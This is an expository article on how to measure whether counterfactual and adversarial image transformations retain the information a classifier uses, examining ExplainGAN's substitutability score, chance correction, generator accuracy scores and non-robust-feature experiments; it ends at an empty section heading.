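# Measuring whether a transformed image keeps the information a classifier uses

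## What is a boundary-crossing explanation, and what could it mean for one to keep the classifier's information?

A boundary-crossing explanation is an altered copy of an image, made to show why an image classifier put the original in one class and not another. A viewer compares the two images side by side, knowing that the classifier puts them in different classes. Researchers have produced such pairs for faces, handwritten digits, clothing and heart scans. A pair may not convey what the classifier responds to, and it is hard to measure whether it does.

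An image classifier is a trained model that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might sort photographs of faces into "eyeglasses" and "no eyeglasses". Engineers train the model on a training set, which contains photographs labelled with the right answers. Its accuracy is the share of photographs it classifies correctly in a test set, which contains labelled photographs that weren't used in training.

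The usual source of such photographs is CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 faces, each labelled for 40 attributes such as eyeglasses, lipstick or black hair. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, trained a separate network for each attribute and reached an average error of 9.20%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the more common answer for each attribute gives an average error of only 19.96%.

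A colour photograph of 178 by 218 pixels, the size of CelebA's aligned faces, is a list of 116,412 numbers. Every possible photograph of that size can therefore be treated as a point in a space with 116,412 dimensions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. Nobody can look at this boundary directly, but a pair of pictures, one from each side, gives a glimpse of it.

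Making the second picture usually requires a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training images. A common kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each network improves by training against the other. The generator makes each picture from a short list of numbers called the latent code. Small changes to the code alter the face but mostly leave it looking like a face, which small changes to the raw pixels do not guarantee.

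### Three ways to probe one decision

Suppose the classifier takes a photograph of a bare-faced woman and returns "no eyeglasses". Why?

An attribution map is a heat map the size of the photograph, in which each pixel's score is its contribution to the decision. The map might highlight the frames for a man in glasses, but the decision about the bare-faced woman depends on the absence of glasses. *ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) argues that attribution maps handle missing objects badly. Maps also work poorly when the evidence is spread out. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical scans in which a disease affects much of the image, so the map highlights nearly all of it.

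An adversarial example adds to the same photograph a faint pattern of pixel changes, computed from the classifier itself. The woman looks exactly as before, but the classifier now returns "eyeglasses". This is easy to do. Rozsa and colleagues tried it on 1,000 CelebA photographs, counting only images above a similarity cutoff meant to keep the change imperceptible. Their stronger method flipped 59.7% of the correct decisions made by separate networks for each attribute, and 73.8% of those made by a single network covering all the attributes. These are averages over 40 attributes, and the rates vary a lot. On the separate networks they could not flip "wearing necklace" at all, so little can be inferred from the averages about eyeglasses. The altered photograph has crossed the boundary, but a viewer cannot see what changed.

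A counterfactual explanation draws a pair of glasses on her face. The class changes, and a person can see what changed with it.

The adversarial example and the counterfactual explanation look like opposites, yet the same recipe can produce both. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as a search for the image x′ that minimises

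d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

where d measures how far x′ has moved from the original x, d′ measures how far the classifier's output f(x′) is from the wanted class y, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that the two are formally equivalent, and that what separates them is whether the changed features mean anything to a person.

Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, since one could find the nearest image that it puts in another class, but it would have no adversarial examples because it would never be wrong. The woman's photograph fits this view. With the faint pattern added, she still has no glasses, so "eyeglasses" is a mistake, but with glasses drawn on, it is the right answer.

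For images, a search for the smallest change that alters the class will usually return an adversarial example, unless something else in the method prevents it. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest point with a different class is likely to lie outside the region where the classifier was trained.

### The conditions in ExplainGAN

Samangouei and colleagues wrote down what they wanted from a boundary-crossing transformation. Let F be a classifier with two classes and x the original image. Their system returns a transformed image t and a mask m, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the picture, such that:

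- F(x) ≠ F(t)
- x ⊙ m ≠ t ⊙ m
- x ⊙ ¬m = t ⊙ ¬m

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so x ⊙ m blanks out everything outside the mask. The symbol ¬m means the mask with its zeros and ones swapped. In words, the predicted class changes, the pixels inside the mask change, and the pixels outside it stay the same. For the bare-faced woman, the mask should cover a glasses-shaped patch around her eyes and exclude her hair, her mouth and the background.

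These conditions are weaker than they seem, because an adversarial example can satisfy all of them if the mask covers every pixel that changed, even if that is the whole photograph. The visible, compact changes in ExplainGAN come from extra penalties during the generator's training. These penalize masks that exceed a set share of the image, ragged masks, mask values between zero and one, and changes outside the mask. Discriminators also push the results towards looking like real images of the target class. Neither the penalties nor the discriminators guarantee success, so a trained generator can still fail any of the conditions on a particular photograph.

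Singla and colleagues use no mask. They require that the image look realistic, that the classifier's output change by the requested amount, and that reversing the change recover the original. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, start from the original's latent code and adjust it until the predicted class changes. They reason that the result will then resemble an example that could have appeared in the data. None of these requirements determines what a viewer can conclude from the image.

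### What "retained information" can mean

Samangouei and colleagues set out to explain why a model chose one class over another. They retrain the classifier on transformed images to obtain a score called substitutability, which their conclusion describes as a measure of how much "label-capturing information" survives. Explaining the model's choice and measuring the surviving information are different goals, and a third arises when a person looks at the image.

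Label information is whatever in an image helps to predict its class, whether or not the explained classifier (the trained model whose decisions need explaining) uses it. Classifier information is whatever in the image the explained classifier's decision depends on. A third kind is the information that a person can see. Each kind can occur without the others, but people probably confuse them because they coincide in cases like a good eyeglasses edit, where the frames predict the label, affect the classifier's decision and are easy to see.

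Chest X-rays provide an example for label information alone. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts know of no visible sign of it. In CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, 41% of scans from White patients and 33% of scans from Black patients are labeled "pleural effusion", or fluid around the lungs. So the information in a scan that reveals race also slightly shifts the odds of the disease label, even though no radiologist can see it.

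A disease classifier does not necessarily use the information about race in a chest X-ray. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that even finding such information in a network's last internal layer is not enough to show that the network uses it. The step that produces the final answer may combine the features in that layer in a way that makes race irrelevant. For such a classifier, the trace of race would be only label information.

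Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, created image changes that carried classifier information alone: they decided one network's answer but were close to useless for predicting the class. He trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then searched for tiny changes that pushed this network to a chosen wrong class while steering ten similar networks towards the right one. The changes worked on the target network 98.6% of the time and on a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. He then trained a new network on the altered pictures, each labelled with the wrong class chosen for it. This network scored 2.5% on real test pictures, where guessing gives 10%, because it had mostly learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible objects.

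Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the construction and also found such changes fragile. After the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training, about 86% of the images returned to their original class, while ordinary adversarial images kept the new class about 95% of the time. They expect a continuum between these images and ordinary adversarial ones. Many invisible changes do carry label information, since Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found features in standard datasets that predict the class well but mean nothing to people.

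A transformed image can differ visibly from the original in ways that are irrelevant to the classification. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a study of face editing with generative models, reports that moving a latent code a long way in the direction that turns a person's head can also change their skin colour. A viewer who saw the original and edited images would notice the change, but skin colour presumably has no bearing on which way a head is facing, and a head-pose classifier doesn't need it.

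Eyeglasses are a more awkward case. In the same study, adding glasses also changed the person's apparent age and gender, because older men wear glasses more often in the generator's training photographs. The change in age is visible, and it is also label information, since age helps predict glasses in those photographs. Whether a given eyeglasses classifier relies on age is unknown. Freiesleben illustrates the danger with a loan application. If a rejected woman sees an accepted alternative that differs from her in several ways, including gender, gender will look like a cause even if the model ignored it.

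### The missing answer key

We can check a classifier's predictions because someone has labelled which faces wear glasses, but no one has labelled the classifier's reasons. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain in which a model makes a prediction, a method explains the prediction, and a score rates the explanation. Only the prediction has a known right answer. We therefore can't verify the explanation, or a score computed from it. The paper calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

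Scores for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier does, can disagree in practice. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on handwritten digits pasted over photographic backgrounds and rated three attribution methods with two such scores. The same method came first on one score and last on the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation of a language system is faithful by looking at it. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and human judgement measures only plausibility. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. For much the same reason, experts cannot supply reference answers to check explanations against.

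Suppose an explanation adds glasses to an image of a woman, and this flips the output of two classifiers. One classifier depends on the bridge across the nose and the other on the glint of the lenses. The drawn glasses have both features, so the viewer sees the same plausible explanation for two different mechanisms. The flip proves that the change contains enough to alter a classifier's output, but not which part of the change was responsible.

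Expectations can also lead people to reject a correct explanation. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) describes a "vicious cycle" in which people count an explanation as correct only when it matches their own view of what matters. If a classifier works in an unexpected way, they then mark the explanation that reveals this as a failure.

The results of Joshi and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell the two situations apart. They altered CelebA faces to cross the boundary of a classifier that separates black hair from blond, and in 17% of cases a second network judged that the person's gender had changed as well. The classifier may depend partly on gender, or the generator may not be able to change hair colour alone easily, if the two go together in its training photographs. The pictures would look the same either way. With a classifier trained only on black-haired men and blond women,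 the share rose to 43%. This shows that what a classifier has learned can affect the images, but it doesn't establish what caused the gender changes in the original 17%.

The same problem remains for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. Researchers can rule out some explanations by replacing the model's weights with random numbers. If a method's output stays the same, it explains nothing about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes up this test for language models. Researchers can also plant a known reason in the training data and check whether it appears in the explanation, though Hedström and colleagues caution that the model may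 have learned to decide in some other way.

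## How does substitutability measure retained information?

Samangouei and colleagues had no labels for a classifier's reasons, so they based their score, substitutability, entirely on accuracy, which is easy to measure. They trained a network on the transformed images. If a face with drawn-on glasses contains whatever makes a face count as "eyeglasses", a network trained on thousands of such faces should recognise eyeglasses in real photographs.

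### The procedure

For the eyeglasses classifier, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Train the classifier on real photographs and record its accuracy on real test photographs. Call this S. It is the ceiling that the transformed images have to match.
2. Transform the training photographs so that they cross the decision boundary.
3. Label each transformed photograph with the class it now appears to belong to. The bare-faced woman with glasses drawn on becomes an example of "eyeglasses".
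4. Train the classifier again, with transformed photographs in place of real ones.
5. Record the retrained classifier's accuracy, A, on the same real test photographs.

Substitutability is A as a percentage of S:

R = 100 × A / S

If S is 96.5% and A is 93.6%, the transformed photographs are 97% substitutable.

The test photographs are all real, so if a network learns to recognise a smudge that the generator leaves on every picture, the smudge won't be there to help it in the test.

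The score applies to a whole set of images, not to individual ones, and no step compares a transformed image with its original.

### How ExplainGAN makes the images

ExplainGAN first sorts the photographs into two groups by the explained classifier's predictions. Each group has its own encoder, a network that compresses a photograph into a latent code. A decoder then turns the code into a reconstruction of the photograph, a transformed version t in the opposite class, and the mask m.

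The decoder redraws the whole picture, including the parts that don't need to change. Samangouei and colleagues therefore also make a composite, which takes the pixels inside the mask from t and all the others from the original x:

composite = x ⊙ (1 − m) + t ⊙ m

For the woman without glasses, the transformed image is a new picture of someone who looks very similar, wearing glasses. The composite is her original photograph with the area around the eyes redrawn.

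During training, one loss term rewards composites that the classifier being explained puts in the target class, and another penalises reconstructions that differ from the original. The remaining terms come from the discriminators and the mask penalties. Samangouei and colleagues also tested two reduced versions, "norec" and "nomask", which presumably lack the reconstruction term and the mask, respectively.

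A high substitutability score means that the transformed images contain label information, but not that the information was retained from the originals. The bare-faced woman has no glasses in the original image, so ExplainGAN has to add them using what it learned in training. It trained on 160,000 faces, 60,000 ultrasound images, or 50,000 pictures of digits or clothes, depending on the dataset, while the classifier had 2,000 training images in each.

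### What the images scored

Samangouei and colleagues used CelebA, the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small greyscale pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST, and their own collection of 72,000 heart ultrasound images. The ultrasound classifier has to distinguish the standard two-chamber and four-chamber views of the heart.

They report accuracies without dividing them by S. The last two columns of this table give that ratio for the lowest score in each row, first as defined and then with an allowance for guessing, which the next part explains. Judging by the notation for composites, the 0 or 1 in a column heading is the class that the altered images stand in for. "Composite 1" in the eyeglasses row therefore means bare faces with glasses added.

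| Class 0 / class 1 | Transformed 0 | Transformed 1 | Composite 0 | Composite 1 | Ceiling | Lowest, % of ceiling | Lowest, chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-chamber / four-chamber view | 95.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 92 | 83 |
| No eyeglasses / eyeglasses | 93.6 | 96.2 | 96.05 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 97 | 94 |
| No moustache / moustache | 76.65 | 75.2 | 74.05 | 71.4 | 83.9 | 85 | 63 |
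| Not black hair / black hair | 75.65 | 74.8 | 79.05 | 77.4 | 84.3 | 89 | 72 |
| Coat / pullover | 75.8 | 73.7 | 84.8 | 69.1 | 94.1 | 73 | 43 |
| Coat / shirt | 79.7 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 91.7 | 78 | 52 |
| Three / eight | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 99 | 98 |
| Four / nine | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99 | 99 |
| Three / five | 98.5 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99 | 98 |

Samangouei and colleagues call the images "nearly perfectly substitutable" on MNIST, ultrasound and eyeglasses, and see much room for improvement on the other face attributes. They don't comment on Fashion-MNIST, which has the lowest score.

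In one case, threes against fives, the transformed images exceeded the ceiling by 0.1 points, making them slightly more than 100% substitutable. A gap that small is probably noise, but the definition allows a larger one, since the generator trained on 25 times as many images as the classifier.

### Subtracting chance

Substitutability does not correct for chance. Random guessing between two equally common classes is right half the time, so with a ceiling of 94.1%, images from which the network learned nothing would still be 53% substitutable.

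The remedy is to subtract the chance level c from both accuracies:

corrected R = 100 × (A − c) / (S − c)

Now 0% means guessing and 100% means matching the ceiling. For the composites that turn coats into pullovers, the two versions give:

- as defined: 69.1 / 94.1 = 73%
- corrected: (69.1 − 50) / (94.1 − 50) = 19.1 / 44.1 = 43%

The example that Samangouei and colleagues use to introduce the score has the same problem. A classifier gets 90% accuracy when trained on real images and 45% when retrained on the new images, so they call the new images 50% substitutable. On a balanced two-class task, which is the kind they study, guessing gives 50%, so 45% is worse than chance and the corrected figure is −12.5%. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10%, and the corrected figure for the same two accuracies would be 44%.

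An accuracy far below chance wouldn't show that the images lack information. A two-class network that is always wrong has learned to tell the classes apart perfectly but swaps their labels. Nakkiran's network, trained on deliberately wrong labels, did something similar.

The correction never changes the order of scores within a row of the table, because S and c are the same for the whole row. It can change the gap between scores in different rows. For example, the uncorrected scores are 91% for the moustache images in the "transformed 0" column and 92% for the ultrasound images in the "composite 0" column, but the corrected scores are 79% and 83%.

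All of this assumes that the two classes are equally common in the test set, which Samangouei and colleagues don't state. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports that only 6.46% of faces in CelebA's training set have eyeglasses, so a program that always answers "no eyeglasses" would be right about 93.5% of the time. If the test set had the same mix, the retrained classifier's 93.6% accuracy would give a corrected score of about 2%, compared with 94% on a balanced test set.

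The moustache row suggests that the test sets were balanced. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) reports that only 4.1% of CelebA faces have a moustache, so always answering "no" would score about 96% on the natural mix. A ceiling of 83.9% would be a strange result to publish for that mix, but much less strange if half the test faces had moustaches. The eyeglasses ceiling of 96.5% also looks plausible for a balanced test, since *Semantic Image Attack* reports 97.93% for an ordinary classifier on 2,500 faces with glasses and 2,500 without. That the test sets were balanced is still an inference, though, and the eyeglasses result depends on it.

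In *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021) report the difference S − A instead of the ratio and call it classifier discrepancy. They trained a classifier to distinguish 5,000 real unsmiling CelebA faces from smiling versions they had made of unsmiling faces. Compared with training on real smiles, accuracy fell by 0.31 ± 0.05 for their weakest method and 0.08 ± 0.03 for their best.

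A difference in accuracy doesn't need correcting for chance, but it should be compared with the loss from a classifier that learned nothing. About half of CelebA's faces are smiling, so that classifier would lose at most about 0.5 in accuracy. The weakest method therefore lost at least 62% as much accuracy as that classifier would, and the best method lost at least 16% as much.

### Replacing one class or both

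An evaluator can replace real images with transformed ones in one class or in both. Samangouei and colleagues tested both options on the ultrasound images. The one-class figures match those in the table above, so the table's results evidently come from replacing one class at a time.

The ExplainGAN paper compares its method with two earlier systems that redraw images from one collection to look like images from another: CycleGAN, which works in both directions, and PixelDA, which works in only one. The ceiling in this comparison is 99.7%, which is 0.1 points higher than before, for unclear reasons.

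| Training images | Class 0 replaced | Class 1 replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDA | 87.6 | – | – |
| CycleGAN | 94 | 64 | 84.1 |
| ExplainGAN "norec", transformed | 94.5 | 83.9 | 96.1 |
| ExplainGAN "nomask", transformed | 93.9 | 97.3 | 95.1 |
| Full ExplainGAN, transformed | 95.5 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| Full ExplainGAN, composite | 91.4 | 95.6 | 91.4 |

In the CycleGAN row, the retrained classifier reaches only 64% with class 1 replaced, but 84.1% when the remaining real images are replaced too. If the score measured only the information in the images, removing good training images shouldn't raise it.

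A likely explanation is that the classifier learned a shortcut. When one class is entirely real and the other entirely generated, any trace of the generator identifies the class. The network can then learn to separate real from generated images without using the chambers of the heart. The real test images have no such trace, so the network tends to put them in the class that stayed real. A network that relied only on this shortcut would score 50% on a balanced test. Replacing both classes with generated images removes most of the shortcut's benefit, because the generator's traces then appear in both.

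Samangouei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but there is good evidence that networks can detect such traces. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used four modern image generators to recreate photographs of bears and big cats. Many of the recreations looked photorealistic, but a network could distinguish them from the real photographs almost perfectly.

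A one-class score therefore depends on both how much label information the images carry and how easily a network can tell that they are generated. The both-class score is less affected by the second factor. On it, the full ExplainGAN scores 97.3%, or 95% after correction, and CycleGAN scores 69% after correction.

The ablation results are less clear. With both classes replaced, the full model beats "norec" by 1.2 points and "nomask" by 2.2. With only class 1 replaced, "nomask" beats the full model by 3.1. So the mask, which shows a viewer where the change is, has no consistent effect on the score. There is no reason to expect one, since a change spread over the whole image can be as useful for training a network as a compact one. Samangouei and colleagues propose measuring compactness separately, by the number of pixels in the mask.

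When both classes are replaced, composites, which leave everything outside the mask unchanged, do worse than fully redrawn images. The retrained classifier's error rate is 8.6% with composites and 2.7% with redrawn images. This may be because some evidence of the original class survives outside the mask, where it now has the opposite label. But composites are not always worse, since those that replace coats in the comparison with pullovers beat the redrawn images by nine points.

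### The same test for image generators

Other researchers had been using almost the same procedure to judge image generators. Ravuri and Vinyals, in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), report that it was invented independently at least four times. One version is the "GAN-train" score from *How good is my GAN?* (2018). *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) applied the idea to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no generator that could completely replace the real data.

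Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every training photograph in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a generated image of the same class. They then trained a standard network (a ResNet-50) on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). CAS differs from substitutability mainly in that the generators create new images from a class label, while ExplainGAN alters a particular photograph to move it into another class.

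The network reached 73.09% accuracy when trained on real data. When trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, it reached 42.65%, or 58% of the real-data accuracy. With images from VQ-VAE-2, a different kind of generator, it reached 54.83%, or 75%. Chance accuracy is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, so subtracting it barely changes these ratios, which may be why nobody worried about it in this setting.

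The usual measure of image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), ranked BigGAN-deep above VQ-VAE-2, the reverse of their order by accuracy. FID compares the mean and spread of the features that an existing network extracts from real and generated images. Lower is better, and BigGAN-deep scored 11.78 while VQ-VAE-2 scored 38.05. Ravuri and Vinyals also ran BigGAN-deep at different settings of a control that trades variety for image quality. Across those settings, the correlation between FID and accuracy was 0.16, whereas it would be strongly negative if FID were a useful predictor. Accuracy fell to 5.1% at the setting with the least variety.

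FID is sometimes useful, however. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) found that the two measures were highly correlated when they varied the settings of their own generator. The safest reading is that FID can help tune one generator but can mislead when comparing different kinds of generator. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a similar mismatch in dermatology, where the architecture with the better distributional scores did not simply produce the better classifier.

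Ravuri and Vinyals also explain that a bad generator could get a good CAS by memorising the training set, or by producing a mix of realistic pictures and noise. The mix can score well because a classifier can learn from the realistic pictures and the test contains no noise. Both problems apply to substitutability. A system that ignored the woman's photograph and returned a stored picture of another person in glasses would score very well without explaining anything about her.

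The best CAS results have since moved much closer to the ceiling. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned a large text-to-image model on ImageNet and reached 69.24%, which is 95% of the same 73.09% ceiling. In medicine, *A Foundational EDM2-Based Generative Model for High-Resolution Synthetic Fetal Ultrasound Imaging* (2026) reports 89.51% with synthetic scans alone, which is 97% of the 92.32% reached with real ones.

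Newer general-purpose image generators have become worse substitutes for real training photographs. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen text-to-image models on 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. Classifiers trained on real photographs reached 73.0% accuracy. Those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, reached 45.5%, and those trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, reached 9.9%, even though newer models follow prompts better and make more polished pictures.

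Classifiers trained on real data easily recognise the individual pictures, but the pictures are too alike and their fine texture is wrong. A low replacement score therefore doesn't prove that each image lacks label information. ExplainGAN's images vary a good deal because it starts from real photographs, but a system that drew the same pair of glasses on every face would have this problem.

Some of the loss comes from redrawing alone. Ravuri and Vinyals encoded and decoded real photographs with VQ-VAE-2, and accuracy fell from 73.09% to 69.90% even though the results looked almost identical to the originals. Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran real photographs through the compression stages of three text-to-image models, and accuracy fell by between 2.4 and 3.3 points. ExplainGAN already produces reconstructions, so an evaluator could retrain on those with their original labels to measure the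 loss from redrawing before any class changes. Samangouei and colleagues don't report this measurement.

### What an evaluator has to fix and report

The percentage can't be calculated without the ceiling, which is the accuracy reached with real data. Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025) use substitutability to compare explanation methods in *DifCluE*. They report an accuracy of 88.1% for their own method and 91.9% for an earlier one, *DISSECT* (2021), but their comparison includes no figure for real data. The ceiling also has to come from the same training recipe as the accuracy it is compared with. Azizi and colleagues' 69.24% is 95% of one real-data baseline in their paper and 91% of another, because a different recipe raised the real-data accuracy to 76.39%.

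The choice of network also affects the ratio, though only slightly in their experiments. For the same kind of generated data, the ratio ranged from 89% to 92% across twelve combinations of architecture and input size. Samangouei and colleagues don't describe the architecture of the classifier they retrained.

Odunlami and colleagues prove that when generated images miss part of the real distribution, two networks can agree on all the generated images and still disagree completely on the missing real ones. Which network training produces depends on the architecture, the random starting point and the optimiser, so luck can affect the result. In a toy version, they moved the synthetic data gradually away from the real data. At one distance, the best runs were as accurate as possible and the worst did no better than chance. With ordinary training on realistic images, however, error on synthetic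 images was a good guide to error on real ones across 90 architectures.

An evaluator should therefore retrain several times with different random seeds and report the spread, as Thiagarajan and colleagues did. The ExplainGAN tables give only one number per cell. The test set had about 6,000 ultrasound images across five views, so the two views in question may account for about 2,400. At 95% accuracy, the choice of test images gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The differences of one to three points between the ablations could easily be partly noise.

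The number of images should also be held constant. The definition uses real and transformed sets of the same size, but Samangouei and colleagues don't state how many transformed images they used. *How good is my GAN?* shows that accuracy varies with the number of generated images until it levels off, and compares each generated set with real data of the same size. Odunlami and colleagues recommend using many more synthetic images than real ones. This is sensible for building a classifier, but in a score it would let the extra images compensate for lower image quality.

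Chance accuracy depends on class balance, as the eyeglasses example showed, and average accuracy can hide complete failure on one class. The network trained on BigGAN-deep's images had zero accuracy on real photographs of balloons and spatulas. *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026) sets a good example by keeping the feature-extraction network fixed, training with three seeds, and using a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

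A transformed image also needs a label, which could be the class the transformation was meant to produce, the explained classifier's new prediction, or the judgment of a person who looks at the image. These disagree whenever a transformation fails. Keeping failed images under the intended label adds wrong labels to the training set, while discarding them limits the score to successful transformations. Either way, the evaluator should report the flip rate, the share of attempted transformations that change the explained classifier's prediction.

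The test labels can be wrong too. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) rechecked samples of CelebA's labels and found errors in 9.60% of the "moustache" labels and 7.09% of the "no moustache" labels. At those rates, a perfect moustache classifier would score only about 92% on a balanced test set. For eyeglasses, the error rates were 3.00% and 0.43%, so a perfect classifier would score about 98%.

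Wrong test labels make substitutability look better than it is. If the errors are random and equally likely in both classes, they pull A and S towards 50% in the same proportion, so the ratio of A to S moves closer to 100%. If the labels were completely random, both accuracies would be 50% and any set of images would appear perfectly substitutable. The corrected score doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts c from both accuracies, and the errors shrink both differences by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

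## Can a change that nobody can see score as informative?

It can. Ilyas and colleagues were studying why adversarial examples exist, but one of their experiments is close to a substitutability test with changes too small to see. They altered training images until a classifier put them in a different class, then labeled each image with its new class. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified the unaltered images far better than chance.

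### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues explain this by dividing features into two kinds. A feature, for them, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the dataset. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. Then:

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over images x and their labels.
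- A useful feature is robust if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum covers every change δ that an adversary may make.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second even with γ = 0.

If y = +1 labels faces with glasses, the darkness of a band across the eyes might be a useful feature, because frames make the band darker on average. If the adversary may change each pixel only slightly, the band stays dark, so the feature is robust. A faint texture that is a little more common in photographs with glasses could also be useful, but equally slight changes might reverse its correlation with glasses.

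Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both raise accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves that on data with a certain structure, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature.

The definition concerns the size of a change, and visibility matters only because people tend to miss small changes. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real images. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

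### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on real images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "the next class on the list".
3. Search for a small change that makes the classifier return the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images alone, and test it on untouched ones.

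For CIFAR-10, the total change could not exceed 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in each picture, each number would change by less than 1% of its range. The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, sorts some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish.

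| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | % of ceiling | Restricted ImageNet accuracy | % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.3 | 100 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 66 | 87.9 | 91 |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7 | 46 | 64.4 | 67 |

Ilyas and colleagues report only the accuracies. The conversion to substitutability, in the "% of ceiling" columns, is not theirs.

Subtracting the 10% chance level lowers the CIFAR-10 figures to 62% and 40%. The 40% is close to the 43% that ExplainGAN's coat-to-pullover composites scored after the same correction, though scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable.

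The chance level for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on, so if the test set kept that mix, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. But training on the altered sets would not push a network toward that answer. With fixed targets, every dog picture was labeled as something else.

With random targets, the visible object doesn't predict the label, because a cat is as likely to be labeled "ship" as anything else. With fixed targets, each kind of object always gets the same wrong label. If every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns the visible shapes will call real cats deer and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore more surprising than the 63.3% with random targets. The network trained on fixed targets gave the shifted answer ("deer" for a cat) on only 16.2% of real images.

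As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with a robust classifier, one trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that small changes rarely alter its answer. With fixed targets, the new network's accuracy on the real labels fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. So the first version's success depended on what the ordinary classifier's changes added to the pictures.

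### What changes when there are only two classes

ExplainGAN works with two classes, so an image can only be changed into the other class. If an evaluator replaces the images in both classes, every visible object corresponds to the wrong label. The harder version of the experiment matches this setup.

A two-class network could give only the right answer or the shifted one, so counting only those two answers in the ten-class results gives a rough idea of what a two-class test might find. In the fixed-target experiment, the network gave the right answer for 43.7% of real images and the shifted one for 16.2%, so the right answer made up 73% of the two combined.

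Nakkiran repeated the experiment with less favourable results. When he limited the total change, the new network gave the right answer on 33.2% of real images and the shifted answer on 27.3%, so the right answer made up 55% of the two combined. When he limited the change to each pixel instead, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, and the right answer's share was only 37%. On a balanced two-class test, that would be worse than guessing. An invisible change could therefore score well in ExplainGAN's setting, but these experiments don't show that it usually would.

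Replacing only one class removes the conflict. Suppose the training set contains real bare faces labelled "no eyeglasses" and bare faces with a faint added pattern labelled "eyeglasses". Neither class contains visible glasses that could compete with the pattern. The new network might learn whatever in the pattern resembles real glasses, or it might just learn to detect altered pictures. These experiments did not test that arrangement.

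### Copying a classifier's features into other pictures

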